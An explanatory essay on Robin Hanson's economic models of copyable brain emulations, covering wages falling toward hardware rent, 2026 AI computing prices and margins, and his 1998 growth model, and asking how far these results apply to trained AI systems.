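# Economic models of copyable human minds, and what they say about AI of human-level ability

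## What brain emulations are, and how trained AI differs from them

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of one particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. Writers on the subject also call it an upload or an "em", the term that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, uses. An emulation would be no cleverer than the person it came from, but because it would be software, someone could copy it, speed it up, pause it, store it or delete it. Since 1994 Hanson and a few others have used mostly ordinary economics to work out what would happen to pay, growth and power in a society where such minds did most of the work.

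These economic models are of interest even if brain emulation never arrives. Trained AI systems, today mostly large language models run as agents, get their abilities from training on data and tasks, not from a scanned brain. But they are software too, so a company that has trained one can run as many instances (running copies) as it has computers for. If copying human-level minds is enough to upend an economy, AI may not need to surpass people to do it. How much we can learn about this from the older models depends on how well their assumptions about digital people describe trained AI.

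### What it takes to emulate a brain

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes a two-step procedure for emulating a brain. Researchers first learn to model the brain's small units, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each unit has limited internal states and limited ways to affect its neighbours, and the model must predict well enough how the unit's state changes as signals come in. The researchers then take apart a real brain, record each unit's type, state and connections, and connect the unit models in the same pattern. Hanson claims that if the models of the parts are good enough, the whole will have the right high-level behaviour, even if it does not match the original in every detail.

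Hanson compares this to moving an old program to a new computer, an analogy he explained to the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, so the old program runs as before. The second method, which brain emulation applies to the mind, requires knowledge of the old hardware but not of the program.

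*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which would convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain.

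Hanson told Horgan that emulation needs three technologies: brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, signal-processing models of every kind of brain cell, and cheap computers. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 technical roadmap divides the problem in much the same way, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by the user djbinder on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates what it would take to scan and run a human brain. It assumes a brain with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, which present methods have to destroy to image. Scanning it with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost something like $100 billion. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary optical microscopes can resolve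 synapses, might reduce that to 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion if engineers optimised it. Running the emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, mainly because the state of every synapse has to be held in memory. On the memo's figures, all the AI chips in the world in 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. Hanson's economic analysis starts at the point where emulations are cheap enough to displace people in almost all jobs, and the first ones would be far too expensive for that.

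The cost of the cell models is harder to estimate. Horgan asked how engineers could emulate an organ that scientists cannot explain. Hanson answered that they need to know only how each type of cell processes signals, as they did when they built working replacements for systems that exchange signals with the brain. This is persuasive for the fast behaviour of neurons, which biophysicists describe well, but less so for learning. The LessWrong memo points out that most existing models freeze the connections between neurons, and that a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a memory or learn a job. Long-term changes in synapses depend on gene expression, protein synthesis, hormones and sleep, and nobody can yet track these changes synapse by synapse in a living brain. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably resemble the original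 person but differ in temperament and in how it learned. Hanson himself expected that uploads would go mad if they were not quite good enough.

Emulation research is still at the scale of small animals. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (2026). After enthusiasts used it to make virtual flies play video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies", since the map omits, among other things, the exact strength of each synapse. There is no complete wiring map of a mouse brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades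 away. Lifelike behaviour is also poor evidence that an emulation has succeeded. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) trained a network to connect a worm's wiring to the simulated body of a fly, and the fly walked very realistically even though the model was biologically meaningless.

### Why economists could work with the idea

A society of unfamiliar machine minds is hard to predict because nobody knows what such minds would want or how they would respond to wages, threats or company. Models of emulations avoid this problem by assuming that the minds behave much like people. Hanson told Andy Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that emulations would argue, fall in love and strive for status much as people do. A social scientist can therefore keep what is known about people and change only what being software changes. Hanson described his method as applying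 standard social science to a standard assumption from science fiction.

Hanson also simplifies by assuming that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that operators can turn ems on and off, copy them, erase them and change their speed, but can do little else to them. He mostly skips the transition and analyzes the new economy once it has settled down. He also assumes that ems will keep human habits that nobody can fully explain, such as swearing.

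The literature is small, and Hanson's 1994 essay for the magazine *Extropy* already contains most of the main ideas. Its central observation is that a copied adult can start work at once, without upbringing or training, so the upload population can grow as fast as factories can make hardware and someone will pay for it. Hanson inferred that pay would fall and that natural selection would again shape human values within a short time, because uploads willing to copy themselves and work for little would soon outnumber the others.

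Four years later, Hanson put part of this into equations in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The paper's 1998 announcement, titled *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, describes the subject as "uploads or AIs" without distinguishing between them. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* takes a textbook growth model and writes labour as L = H + U, where H is the work of humans and U is the work of machines intelligent enough to replace them. The machines may be free agents that borrow money to pay for their own creation and repay it from their wages, or they may belong to investors who collect those wages. The same equations cover both cases, and they don't assume that the machines are scanned brains.

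Carl Shulman moved the discussion from single workers to groups. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The paper is about emulations, but Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general in a talk at Oxford in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Hanson replied to the paper at length in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*.

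*The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), by Hanson, is the fullest treatment, covering topics from the cooling pipes of em cities to em law, marriage and politics. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), complained that the book tacitly assumes that ems are as human as anyone else. He thought an author who was really agnostic about that would have given about half the pages to the biological humans of the period, whereas Hanson gave them about 2 percent. This is a reasonable objection to the book's emphasis, but it has little effect on the predictions about wages and output, which depend on ems acting like people, whatever they feel. Shulman likewise says that sufficiently similar emulations could replace humans in almost any cognitive task whether or not they have mental states.

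A more damaging problem is that Hanson expected emulation to come first. In 1994 he supposed that computers would match the brain's processing power well before programmers knew how to write human-level software, so porting a brain would be quicker. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. In September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still put human-level AI at least a century away. Trained AI does not yet match people at everything, but it already does skilled work such as programming, while nobody has emulated even a fly. Part of the reason may be that training has the advantage Hanson saw in porting, since engineers can produce a capable system without first understanding how intelligence works.

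In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson argues that ems would matter even if they arrived in an economy already full of capable programs. He writes that mental work is so varied, and brain software so well integrated, that ems could keep many jobs. His book's scenario would stay relevant even if ems earned only a tenth of world income. He therefore raised his estimate of the chance that the book is a useful guide from at least 5 percent to 80 percent. The argument assumes that no single team will suddenly build a system better than all others at nearly everything, and that matching brains at what they do best will long remain very expensive with ordinary software. If trained systems can match them cheaply, there will be little paid work left for ems. The economics of copying would then apply, if at all, to the trained systems.

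### AI with a ceiling on its ability

Many arguments about the dangers of AI involve a system far more intelligent than any person. One way to test how much they depend on that level of intelligence is to consider capped-capability AI, meaning AI assumed, for the sake of argument, to be no more able than the best humans.

Emulation models meet this condition by design. An em gets its ability from a person, and Hanson assumes that only a limited set of tweaks can improve it. The typical worker in *The Age of Em* is about as select as an Olympic gold medallist or a head of state, but still within the human range. When such a model predicts an upheaval, the cause must be copying, speed, storage or low cost. Hanson thought those were enough. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he forecast a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and named human-level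 machine intelligence as a technology that could produce it.

The cap applies to each mind separately. A million copies of an expert, all running at a thousand times human speed, might achieve things that no person could, and in the models that is a result to explain. The cap does not describe any existing system, since trained AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Whether such a cap could last is a separate question. A danger that appears under the cap does not depend on superhuman intelligence, but finding no danger there gives no reassurance about AI above the cap.

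### Where emulations and trained models differ

Both kinds of mind run on computers, and an operator can copy, pause or delete either. The table lists the differences that matter most for the economics.

| | Brain emulation | Trained AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of abilities | One person's brain, with the skills that person had learned | Training on data and tasks |
| Origin of values | Human evolution and the life of the original person | Training that the developer chooses, with imperfect control over the outcome |
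| Owner | Unsettled: the em itself, its creditors or investors, or a slaveholder | Usually the developer; anyone can download and run an open-weight model |
| Pay | In most versions the em earns a wage and covers its own hardware and energy | None; customers pay the developer or whoever runs the hardware |
| Learning on the job | Continuous, as in a person; each copy keeps its own lessons | Parameters usually stay fixed in use; instances rely on context and notes until the developer retrains the model |
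| Redesign | Very limited | Routine: developers retrain, adapt, shrink and replace models |

The row on values shows where trained AI differs most from what Hanson had in mind. He told Horgan that programmers can write desires into a program explicitly, while ems inherit theirs from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". Trained models fit neither description. Developers choose the data and the rewards, and then have to test what values the model ended up with. An economist cannot assume that such a system fears deletion or wants an income, as a person might, or that it wants what its developer intended.

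Trained AI is ordinarily owned. The emulation literature describes ems as wage earners, but it also considers the possibility that they could be owned. *The Age of Em* allows for em slavery, though it adds that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. The 1994 essay warns that treating uploads as property might be especially unwise, because sharply segregated classes have tended to rebel, and a footnote extends the warning to any AI "capable of wanting to revolt".

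Ems learn differently from trained AI because of the hardware they copy. The LessWrong memo notes that an artificial neural network is trained and used in separate stages, while a brain has no such division. An em that has mastered a job is a new asset, and the way to spread its skill is to copy it. A developer of trained AI can instead collect the experience of many instances, train on it once, and pass the improvement to all later instances.

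A result from the emulation models carries over to trained AI only if the assumptions that produce it also hold for trained AI, so each result has to be checked separately. The 1998 growth model appears to carry over easily. It needs machines that can replace human workers and that factories can produce in quantity, but it does not depend on those machines being human. In contrast, the prediction in *The Age of Em* that ems will tend to be married, religious and early risers does not carry over to language models, because Hanson bases it on a link between those traits and productivity in people.

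In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and agrees to another copy of herself if the copy's life would be worth living at the going wage. With a trained model, the owner makes the decision instead, by comparing what one more instance would earn with what the hardware costs to rent. Hanson's derivation therefore doesn't apply to trained models. His conclusion about wages may still be true of them, since the owner's calculation could push the pay of digital labour in the same direction, but it needs a new argument.

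## Why copying pushes the pay of digital workers towards the cost of hardware

Hanson first argued in 1994 that copying would lower pay, using the example of an uploaded contract lawyer making a series of decisions. Nobody coerces her, and she starts out no poorer than other lawyers. Wages in her profession still fall a long way, because copying is cheap and a few uploads with modest needs can borrow the money to make copies.

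### The contract lawyer and her copies

Suppose someone offers to pay for a copy of the lawyer in the example, who does not care whether the world contains more people like her. She would keep her job, spouse and paintings, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. Since the copy could practise law from its first day, that depends on whether its wages, plus the interest on any money it starts with, would pay for some minimum standard of living.

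The copy may not need money to start with. If lawyers earn well above the minimum, a lender can pay for the copy's new brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist. The lender might be the original lawyer or an outside investor, and might share the risk, as in a joint investment. Hanson suggests that lenders could discourage default by refusing anyone whose copy-relative had defaulted on purpose, or by lending to a whole family of copies at once.

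Hanson then considers how the lawyer might feel about having copies. She may like their company but dislike competing with them for clients. Weighing both, she settles on the lowest expected income at which she would make another copy, and she has a reason to keep making copies while the market pays more than that.

A few uploads willing to copy themselves for low pay can be enough to lower the wage for everyone in their occupation. Suppose contract lawyers earn $200,000 a year, and an upload's hardware costs $30,000 a year, including loan repayments. Ann, an upload, makes copies as long as each will have at least $50,000 a year left to live on. Ben, another upload, is satisfied with $10,000. As their copies compete for clients, the wage falls. Ann stops copying herself when it reaches $80,000, but Ben continues until it reaches $40,000. By then, every other contract lawyer has to work for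 about that much or leave the occupation.

Ben's copies can fill the whole market even if thousands of other uploads refuse to copy themselves. The only condition Hanson sets on the number of willing copiers is that there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. The profession ends up larger than before, but many of its former members are out of work, and copies of one person hold a large fraction of the jobs.

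Hanson expected pay to fall faster in some trades than in others. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so they would compete with programmers before janitors. A family of near-identical minds might do badly at work that calls for varied ideas, although in contract law a large number of standardised workers could find it easier to build a reputation. Newcomers also need time to learn each job, mostly by watching colleagues. But uploads will make copies to learn even a trade that no upload has trained for, if it pays more than an upload's minimum after the cost of learning it and someone will lend the money.

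Wages stop falling when they reach subsistence, or earlier if almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. Hanson defines subsistence as the standard of living below which a worker's productivity would drop so much that it could not afford even the lower standard. He did not expect people's reluctance to make copies to hold wages up for long, because investors would seek out the few capable people willing to live on very little. He expected uploads to give up "frills" but keep any spending that made them more productive in the long run, so they would not become as poor as possible.

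### A formula for em pay

Hanson later broke the wage into its parts in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview with the science site. If factories can make many em computers fast, he said, the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of three costs:

pay = hardware rent + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + the margin needed to make two rivals compete

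Hardware rent is the cost of using a computer for a period, whether the user hires it or owns it. Training is a fixed cost, since one em learns the job and the others are copies of it. The margin makes it worthwhile for a second em to enter the trade. If two equally good ems expected to undercut each other down to their running costs, neither could expect to recover the cost of its training, and the second would stay away.

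Suppose that hardware for one em costs $10,000 a year, that training a specialist costs $200,000 for each year the skill stays useful, and that a rival will enter for an extra $2,000 per copy. The number of copies then makes a large difference to pay:

| Yearly cost per copy | 10 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware rent | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of training | $20,000 | $20 |
| Margin for competition | $2,000 | $2,000 |
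| Pay | $32,000 | $12,020 |

In a trade that employs many copies, training adds almost nothing to the price of their labour, however long and expensive it was. A rare speciality can still pay well above the cost of hardware. Hanson conceded to io9 that minimum wage laws could keep pay higher, but he expected them to make the places that passed them less competitive. The higher the legal minimum was above the market wage, the more eagerly businesses would evade it with hidden copies.

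*The Age of Em* puts the wage "near the full cost" of an em's hardware, in a passage that Caplan quoted for Econlib. The book's rough figure is about double hardware costs, but a commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that wages would equal them. The commenter reasoned that owners would auction computing time whenever it became available, and many ems would bid everything they earned rather than stop running. The commenter also argued that any em earning more than its hardware cost would lose its job to a copy willing to work for a cent less.

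Hanson replied that clans (all the copies of one original) would prevent this by contract. The clan pays for training and marketing and receives a fraction of each copy's wages, so a copy cannot agree to work for bare subsistence. Clans without such contracts would go bankrupt. The reader answered that contracts have to be enforced, and that a single copy who broke its contract and sold its labour cheaply would wipe out the clan's margin. Hanson's reply explains why clans would want these contracts, but not what would stop a trained copy from leaving. A developer of trained AI faces less of this risk as long as it keeps the model's weights secret, because nobody else can then run a copy.

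### What a machine has to earn

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an investor's calculation takes the place of the lawyer's. Suppose an investor buys a computer that can do one worker's job, uses it for a year and sells it. The computer will have lost value, because new ones have become cheaper. It is a good purchase only if the computer earns the interest that the money would have brought elsewhere, plus the loss in value. Hanson writes this as Y_M = (I − ln′P)P. Here Y_M is the marginal product of computers (what one more of them adds to output in a year), P is the price of a computer, I is the interest rate, and ln′P is the proportional rate at which the price changes. With falling prices ln′P is negative, so the condition amounts to:

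required yearly earnings = (interest rate + yearly rate of price decline) × price

In Hanson's numerical example, computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year. At 5 percent interest, a $30,000 computer has to earn (0.05 + 0.35) × $30,000, or $12,000 a year. If prices were steady, $1,500 would be enough. Rapid progress in hardware therefore makes any given machine expensive to own and gives investors a reason to wait for a cheaper one. The model leaves out wear, which would raise the required earnings.

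Nobody buys computers to do a job while the wage is below what a computer has to earn to justify its price. Once computers are cheap enough, investors keep buying them until the wage of one more machine worker equals what its computer has to earn. From then on, the wage falls with the price of computers. Two years later, a computer costs $15,000 and has to earn only $6,000, so competition lowers the wage to $6,000. A human doing the same job faces the same wage, and the model's conclusions about human pay follow from this.

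The argument that pay falls towards the cost of hardware applies to a trained model only if its owner faces competition. Hanson's investors keep adding machines until the extra profit is gone, but a firm with the only suitable model might stop much earlier.

### Pay can fall, or rent can rise

If pay has to equal hardware rent, either one could adjust to match the other. Hanson's growth model assumes that pay adjusts. The price of computers follows a path set outside the model, and factories can instantly supply any number of machines at that price, so an order for ten million more does not raise it. Economists call this perfectly elastic supply. Hanson's formula for em pay relies on the same condition, as it applies when factories can make many em computers fast.

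Now suppose chip factories are already running at full capacity, and each chip can host a digital engineer whose work is worth $200,000 a year. Companies that want engineers bid for the chips. If there are too few chips to noticeably increase the supply of engineers, the rent on a chip rises towards $200,000. Pay equals hardware rent here too, but the work costs customers as much as before, and most of the money goes to the chips' owners.

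The digital engineer in this example lives at subsistence, in the sense that its pay only just covers the hardware, power and bandwidth it runs on. If chips are scarce, those expenses could be very high, so "subsistence" is a poor guide to how cheap a digital worker is. In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, the blog Bayesian Investor asked whether near-subsistence meant wages 1 percent above the minimum or 50 percent above it, and thought that Hanson hinted at 50. It also said that one could just as plausibly describe ems as rich by present standards but with high living expenses, and doubted that any objective unit of value could settle the matter.

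Such scarcity gives manufacturers a strong reason to build more factories, so the rent should eventually fall to the cost of supplying another chip. How long the high rents last depends on how quickly the chip industry can grow. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* considers an argument that relies on fast growth, in which AI hardware may be much easier to multiply than other physical capital, such as the American railway network.

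### Computing prices in 2026

The market for AI computing in 2026 is only a rough test, because no model yet does everything a human professional does. The technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in a blog post that if a true human-level software engineer could run on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, based on the market rate for engineers. That is 15 times the spot price, the price of renting a chip without a long-term contract, which works out to about $17,000 a year.

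Dwarkesh Patel expects the rent to rise, rather than assuming that the engineer's pay would fall to $17,000. Spot prices had already risen more than 40 percent since February 2026. AI developers often pay more than the spot price because they need large, secure blocks of computing to protect their models and their customers' data. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips, roughly twice the spot price.

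The estimate of $250,000 depends on engineers staying valuable after ten million digital ones have joined them. Dwarkesh Patel defends this by comparison with skilled immigration, which economists generally believe does not lower wages in the long run, because more workers also bring more specialisation and innovation. He admits that the shock might be too big and too fast for this to hold. This is a serious qualification, because immigrants arrive over years, into an economy that can build offices and find managers for them, whereas a developer can start new instances as soon as it has the chips. A reader of the post argued that the figure could drop to $50,000 once coding agents had taken over the work, and that in a field such as drug development, where somebody still has to run trials on people, intelligence would soon stop being the bottleneck.

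Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis and no relation to Dwarkesh Patel, gave more detailed figures on Dwarkesh's podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He said that computing usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt of electric power the chips draw, while Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. These figures imply a gross margin of 70 to 80 percent. Dwarkesh Patel's post puts Anthropic's margin at 40 percent in 2025. For 2026, it puts the margin on inference (running a trained model to do work) with Anthropic's Fable model at probably above 80 percent, though perhaps not on the most recently rented computing.

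Dwarkesh Patel supposed that a gigawatt of computing could support roughly a million digital white-collar workers. At the usual cost of computing, the hardware for each would cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year. If each did $100,000 worth of work a year, a gigawatt would bring in $100 billion a year. Dylan Patel accepted the arithmetic but pointed out that adding a million software engineers would lower the cost of a software engineer.

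Hanson's reasoning implies that such a wide gap between what work sells for and what its hardware costs should close. Dwarkesh Patel found it odd that the price of computing had not risen to nearly what Anthropic and OpenAI could earn from it, and asked why. Dylan Patel explained that builders usually sell their computing before it exists. A cloud company needs a customer's commitment to borrow the money for a data centre, so it agrees on a price early and has little bargaining power. SpaceX had built first and looked for customers afterwards, and could charge $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. Even so, he expected most computing to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027.

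Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that SpaceX could recover its investment within a year at the prices it charged. He expected its suppliers to want a share of the return. Memory makers were already raising their prices quickly, while the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC was raising its prices slowly. Some of the rent on a digital worker's hardware therefore goes to the firms that make the hardware's parts.

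### How long chips can stay scarce

Dwarkesh Patel's post splits the yearly tripling of the leading developers' computing power into three factors: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories, and 1.8 from moving advanced manufacturing capacity from other devices to AI. None would be easy to increase. New factories need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and will be in short supply until at least 2030. The transfer from other devices will reach a limit by the end of 2027, when AI will be using 86 percent of one leading production process.

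There is a strong incentive to expand chip production. On the podcast, Dwarkesh Patel calculated that about $6 billion of investment in chip factories yields enough chips each year to fill a gigawatt of data centres, and that a gigawatt was bringing in about $100 billion a year. Over five years, the chips from that one investment could generate more than $1 trillion in sales, before subtracting the cost of the data centres, power and everything else. He found it hard to believe that nobody would pay for more lithography mirrors. Dylan Patel agreed that production would expand, but said that demand takes a long time to reach the far end of the supply chain. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, had only recently accepted that it needed to make enough for 100 lithography machines a year by the end of the decade.

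Dwarkesh Patel also gives a reason to distrust his own forecast. The biologist Paul Ehrlich once bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of commodities would become more expensive in the decade up to 1990. It became cheaper, and economists often cite the bet to show how high prices encourage people to find substitutes and new supplies. Patel guesses that computing is different, because its supply is much less elastic than that of metals and it has fewer substitutes. He also notes that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades. But he expects computing to become cheap again eventually, when robots can turn sand and copper into computers and the price falls towards the cost of raw materials and tools.

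This forecast can be reconciled with Hanson's because the two mostly cover different periods. Hanson mostly describes an economy that has had time to adjust, in which factories can make em computers as fast as anyone wants them. Dwarkesh Patel is writing about the next few years, when factories can't keep up with demand. Digital labour could start out very expensive and still become very cheap later.

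Better software can also lower the price of digital work while chips remain expensive. Hanson noted in a footnote to the 1994 essay that he meant wages per product, not per hour, and the prices of AI services show why the difference matters. According to Vonng's *A price list for 2036*, one analysis found that the lowest price for reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 every year. A study published in March 2026 found that the price of tokens, the units of text that models process, fell about 600-fold overall between 2020 and 2026. Yet flagship models hardly became cheaper, because developers kept using more computing to improve their best models.

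For capped-capability AI, the price of a fixed level of ability is more relevant than the price of a flagship model, which can stay high because each year's flagship does more. If models stopped improving at the level of the best humans, developers could still find ways to run them on less hardware, and the price of each piece of work would fall even if the cost of renting a chip did not. But prices may not keep falling as fast as they have recently, because some of the savings came from research aimed mainly at making models more capable.

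### Open-weight models and the developer's margin

Each part of Hanson's pay formula has a counterpart in the 2026 market. A developer pays for hardware and spreads the cost of training over every instance it runs. Dwarkesh Patel thinks this gives AI very strong economies of scale, whereas each person has to learn a skill from scratch. The rest of the price depends on how much better a model is than the next best one. Customers keep the remaining benefit, which Dylan Patel believes has been the largest share so far. He said that trading firms such as Jane Street make far more from the models than Anthropic makes in profit by selling them the service.

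Open-weight models take away much of the developer's power over price. In the io9 interview, Hanson predicted that some people would offer themselves as "open source ems", free to copy and ready for any task. A downloadable model is similar, except that no person has to volunteer. Dylan Patel described how easily someone can start a business with one by renting a rack of Nvidia chips, downloading the weights of the Chinese model Kimi, installing free software to run it and offering the service on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, anyone who does this will take in more than the computing costs.

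As more firms enter, competition for customers lowers the price of the service and competition for chips raises the rent, so the seller's margin shrinks. Dylan Patel said this competition had already begun to push up the price of computing. The firms don't have to recover the cost of training the model, so that part of the formula drops out of the price. Open-weight models therefore bring the price of digital work closer to hardware rent, as Hanson's argument predicts, but when chips are scarce they also help raise that rent.

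High chip rents may also favour the best closed models. Suppose a strong model finishes a task in one chip-hour and a free, weaker one needs two. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the strong model saves $2 of computing, so its developer can charge up to $2 for the task. At $20 an hour, the developer can charge up to $20. This is called the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to a good product and a poor one makes the good one relatively cheaper. Dwarkesh Patel expects it to let the leading developers charge a very large premium. They would lose that premium if rivals caught up, or if they had to hold back their best models for safety reasons, which Dylan Patel said was already happening.

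### What subsistence means for a system that earns nothing

Hanson considered unpaid AI workers as early as a 1994 essay. He wrote that having loyal human-level AIs could be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, so the owner would have hardly any reason to work. In a footnote, he added that the computers of the time might have been good enough for a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer.

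Hanson is more cautious about language models than about ems. In Info-Tech's interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he said that "there's still a vast space of what they could become". He also said he expects trade, money and capitalism to last indefinitely. His wage result relies much more on these than on human psychology, so it should be among the easier parts of his work to extend to language models.

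A trained model needs no income, so "subsistence" means something different for it. People who earn less than subsistence go hungry, and an em that can't pay for its hardware faces what Hanson calls eviction from its brain and body. The owner of a trained model stops running an instance when its work is worth less than the hardware it occupies. Subsistence for a trained model is therefore the owner's break-even point, not a measure of whether the system is content or in need.

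The owner also has no expense like the $50,000 a year that Ann wanted for each of her copies. Hanson had to argue that a few uploads would accept a hard life and that their copies would take over the market, but a developer doesn't need volunteers. If many developers with similar models compete for the same customers, the price of digital work should fall to hardware rent more directly than it does in the em economy.

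A developer with no close rival may prefer to run fewer instances. Suppose hardware costs $15,000 a year per instance, and customers would pay $100,000 a year each for 1,000 instances but only $20,000 each for 10,000. The developer would earn $85 million a year from 1,000 instances and $50 million from 10,000. Hanson thought that some families of uploads would limit their copies in this way to control prices, and that they would have to organise to do it. A company that holds the only copy of the weights can already limit copies without such organising. Control over most of the world's computing would have a similar effect.

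Hanson told io9 that supply and demand determine the price of labour, but not whether ems would be slaves or free citizens. He added that higher wages attracted slavers in the past, which is why he saw little profit in em slavery. By this reasoning, owning a digital worker is most valuable when its work sells for much more than its hardware costs. A developer whose model brings in $50 million on $10 million to $15 million of computing has a strong reason to keep it as property, whereas the owner of an open-weight model that anyone can run would lose very little by freeing it.

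## Economic growth and human wages when minds can be manufactured

Pay has risen for two centuries, through all the automation since the first power looms, even though people must accept the machines' wage in any job that machines can do for less. Hanson built his 1998 growth model to explain how both can be true. In the model, machines raise human wages while they do a few jobs but can lower them once they do most jobs. Economic growth also becomes about ten times faster at that point.

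### How the model works

Hanson starts from a production function, an equation that gives an economy's yearly output from its inputs:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent. The inputs multiply each other, so more computers make workers more productive. But labour is a sum, L = H + U, so a machine worker (U) adds exactly as much as a human worker (H) would.

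Under competition, each worker earns their marginal product, which in this model is αY/L. While machine workers are too expensive to build, all labour is human and the wage is αY/H, which rises whenever output grows faster than the population. Once computers are cheap enough for investors to add machine workers, the wage falls with the price of computers.

Growth speeds up at the same moment. Let g be the growth rate of output, a the growth rate of general technology, h the growth rate of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. With a constant interest rate, investors add ordinary capital at the same rate as output grows, g. They add computers faster, at g + p, because computers keep getting cheaper. Before machine workers arrive, labour grows only at h, so:

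g = a + αh + βg + γ(g + p), which gives g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Afterwards, factories can produce labour too, and it grows at g + p like any other computer:

g = a + βg + (α + γ)(g + p), which gives g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Growth in an economy of brain emulations (ems) does not depend on human population growth. *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) gives Hanson's explanation. An industrial economy can build machines quickly, but its supply of skilled workers grows slowly, so each additional machine is worth less. In an em economy, factories can make workers as fast as they make the machines those workers run.

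Nothing in these equations refers to brains, so they apply to trained AI systems with robot bodies as well as to emulations.

### From 4 percent growth to 45 percent

For his main example, Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent. Computer prices again halve every two years, so p is about 0.35. Before machine workers:

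g = (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) / 0.48 = 4.3 percent a year

This is close to the growth the world economy was used to, and doubles output every 16 years. With machine workers:

g = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / 0.23 = 45 percent a year

Output now doubles every 18 months. The number of workers grows faster, at g + p, or about 80 percent a year, so output per worker falls.

Hanson calls these parameters conservative, mainly because the exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. If he raises the exponents by a fifth and lowers technology growth to keep the starting rate the same, the new doubling time is less than six months. However, assuming no wear and an instant supply of machine workers is generous.

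In a variation on the model, technology improves with experience, as when a factory's unit costs fall as it produces more. Hanson sets the strength of this effect to reproduce past growth. Lowering the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, with machines taking up the difference, then shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and the growth rate keeps rising. A model this sensitive to a change of one percentage point should not be used for forecasting, and Hanson relies on the version with fixed rates of progress.

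### How much depends on cheaper hardware

The jump from 4.3 to 45 percent occurs both because factories can now make workers and because those workers become cheaper every year. Hanson did not separate the two effects, but his equation makes it easy to do so. The table below shows a new calculation that changes only how fast computer prices fall.

| Computer prices | Growth before machine workers | Growth after | Doubling time after |
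|---|---|---|---|
| Never fall | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Halve every 10 years | 3.2% | 12% | 5.6 years |
| Halve every 5 years | 3.4% | 21% | 3.4 years |
| Halve every 2 years (Hanson's case) | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |

If hardware never gets cheaper, being able to manufacture workers makes growth only about one and a half times as fast, at least with the strongly diminishing returns in Hanson's model. Human wages stop rising but don't fall. Most of his tenfold acceleration therefore comes not from copying itself but from assuming that a quarter of the economy's inputs, which used to be human labour, start to get cheaper as quickly as computers do.

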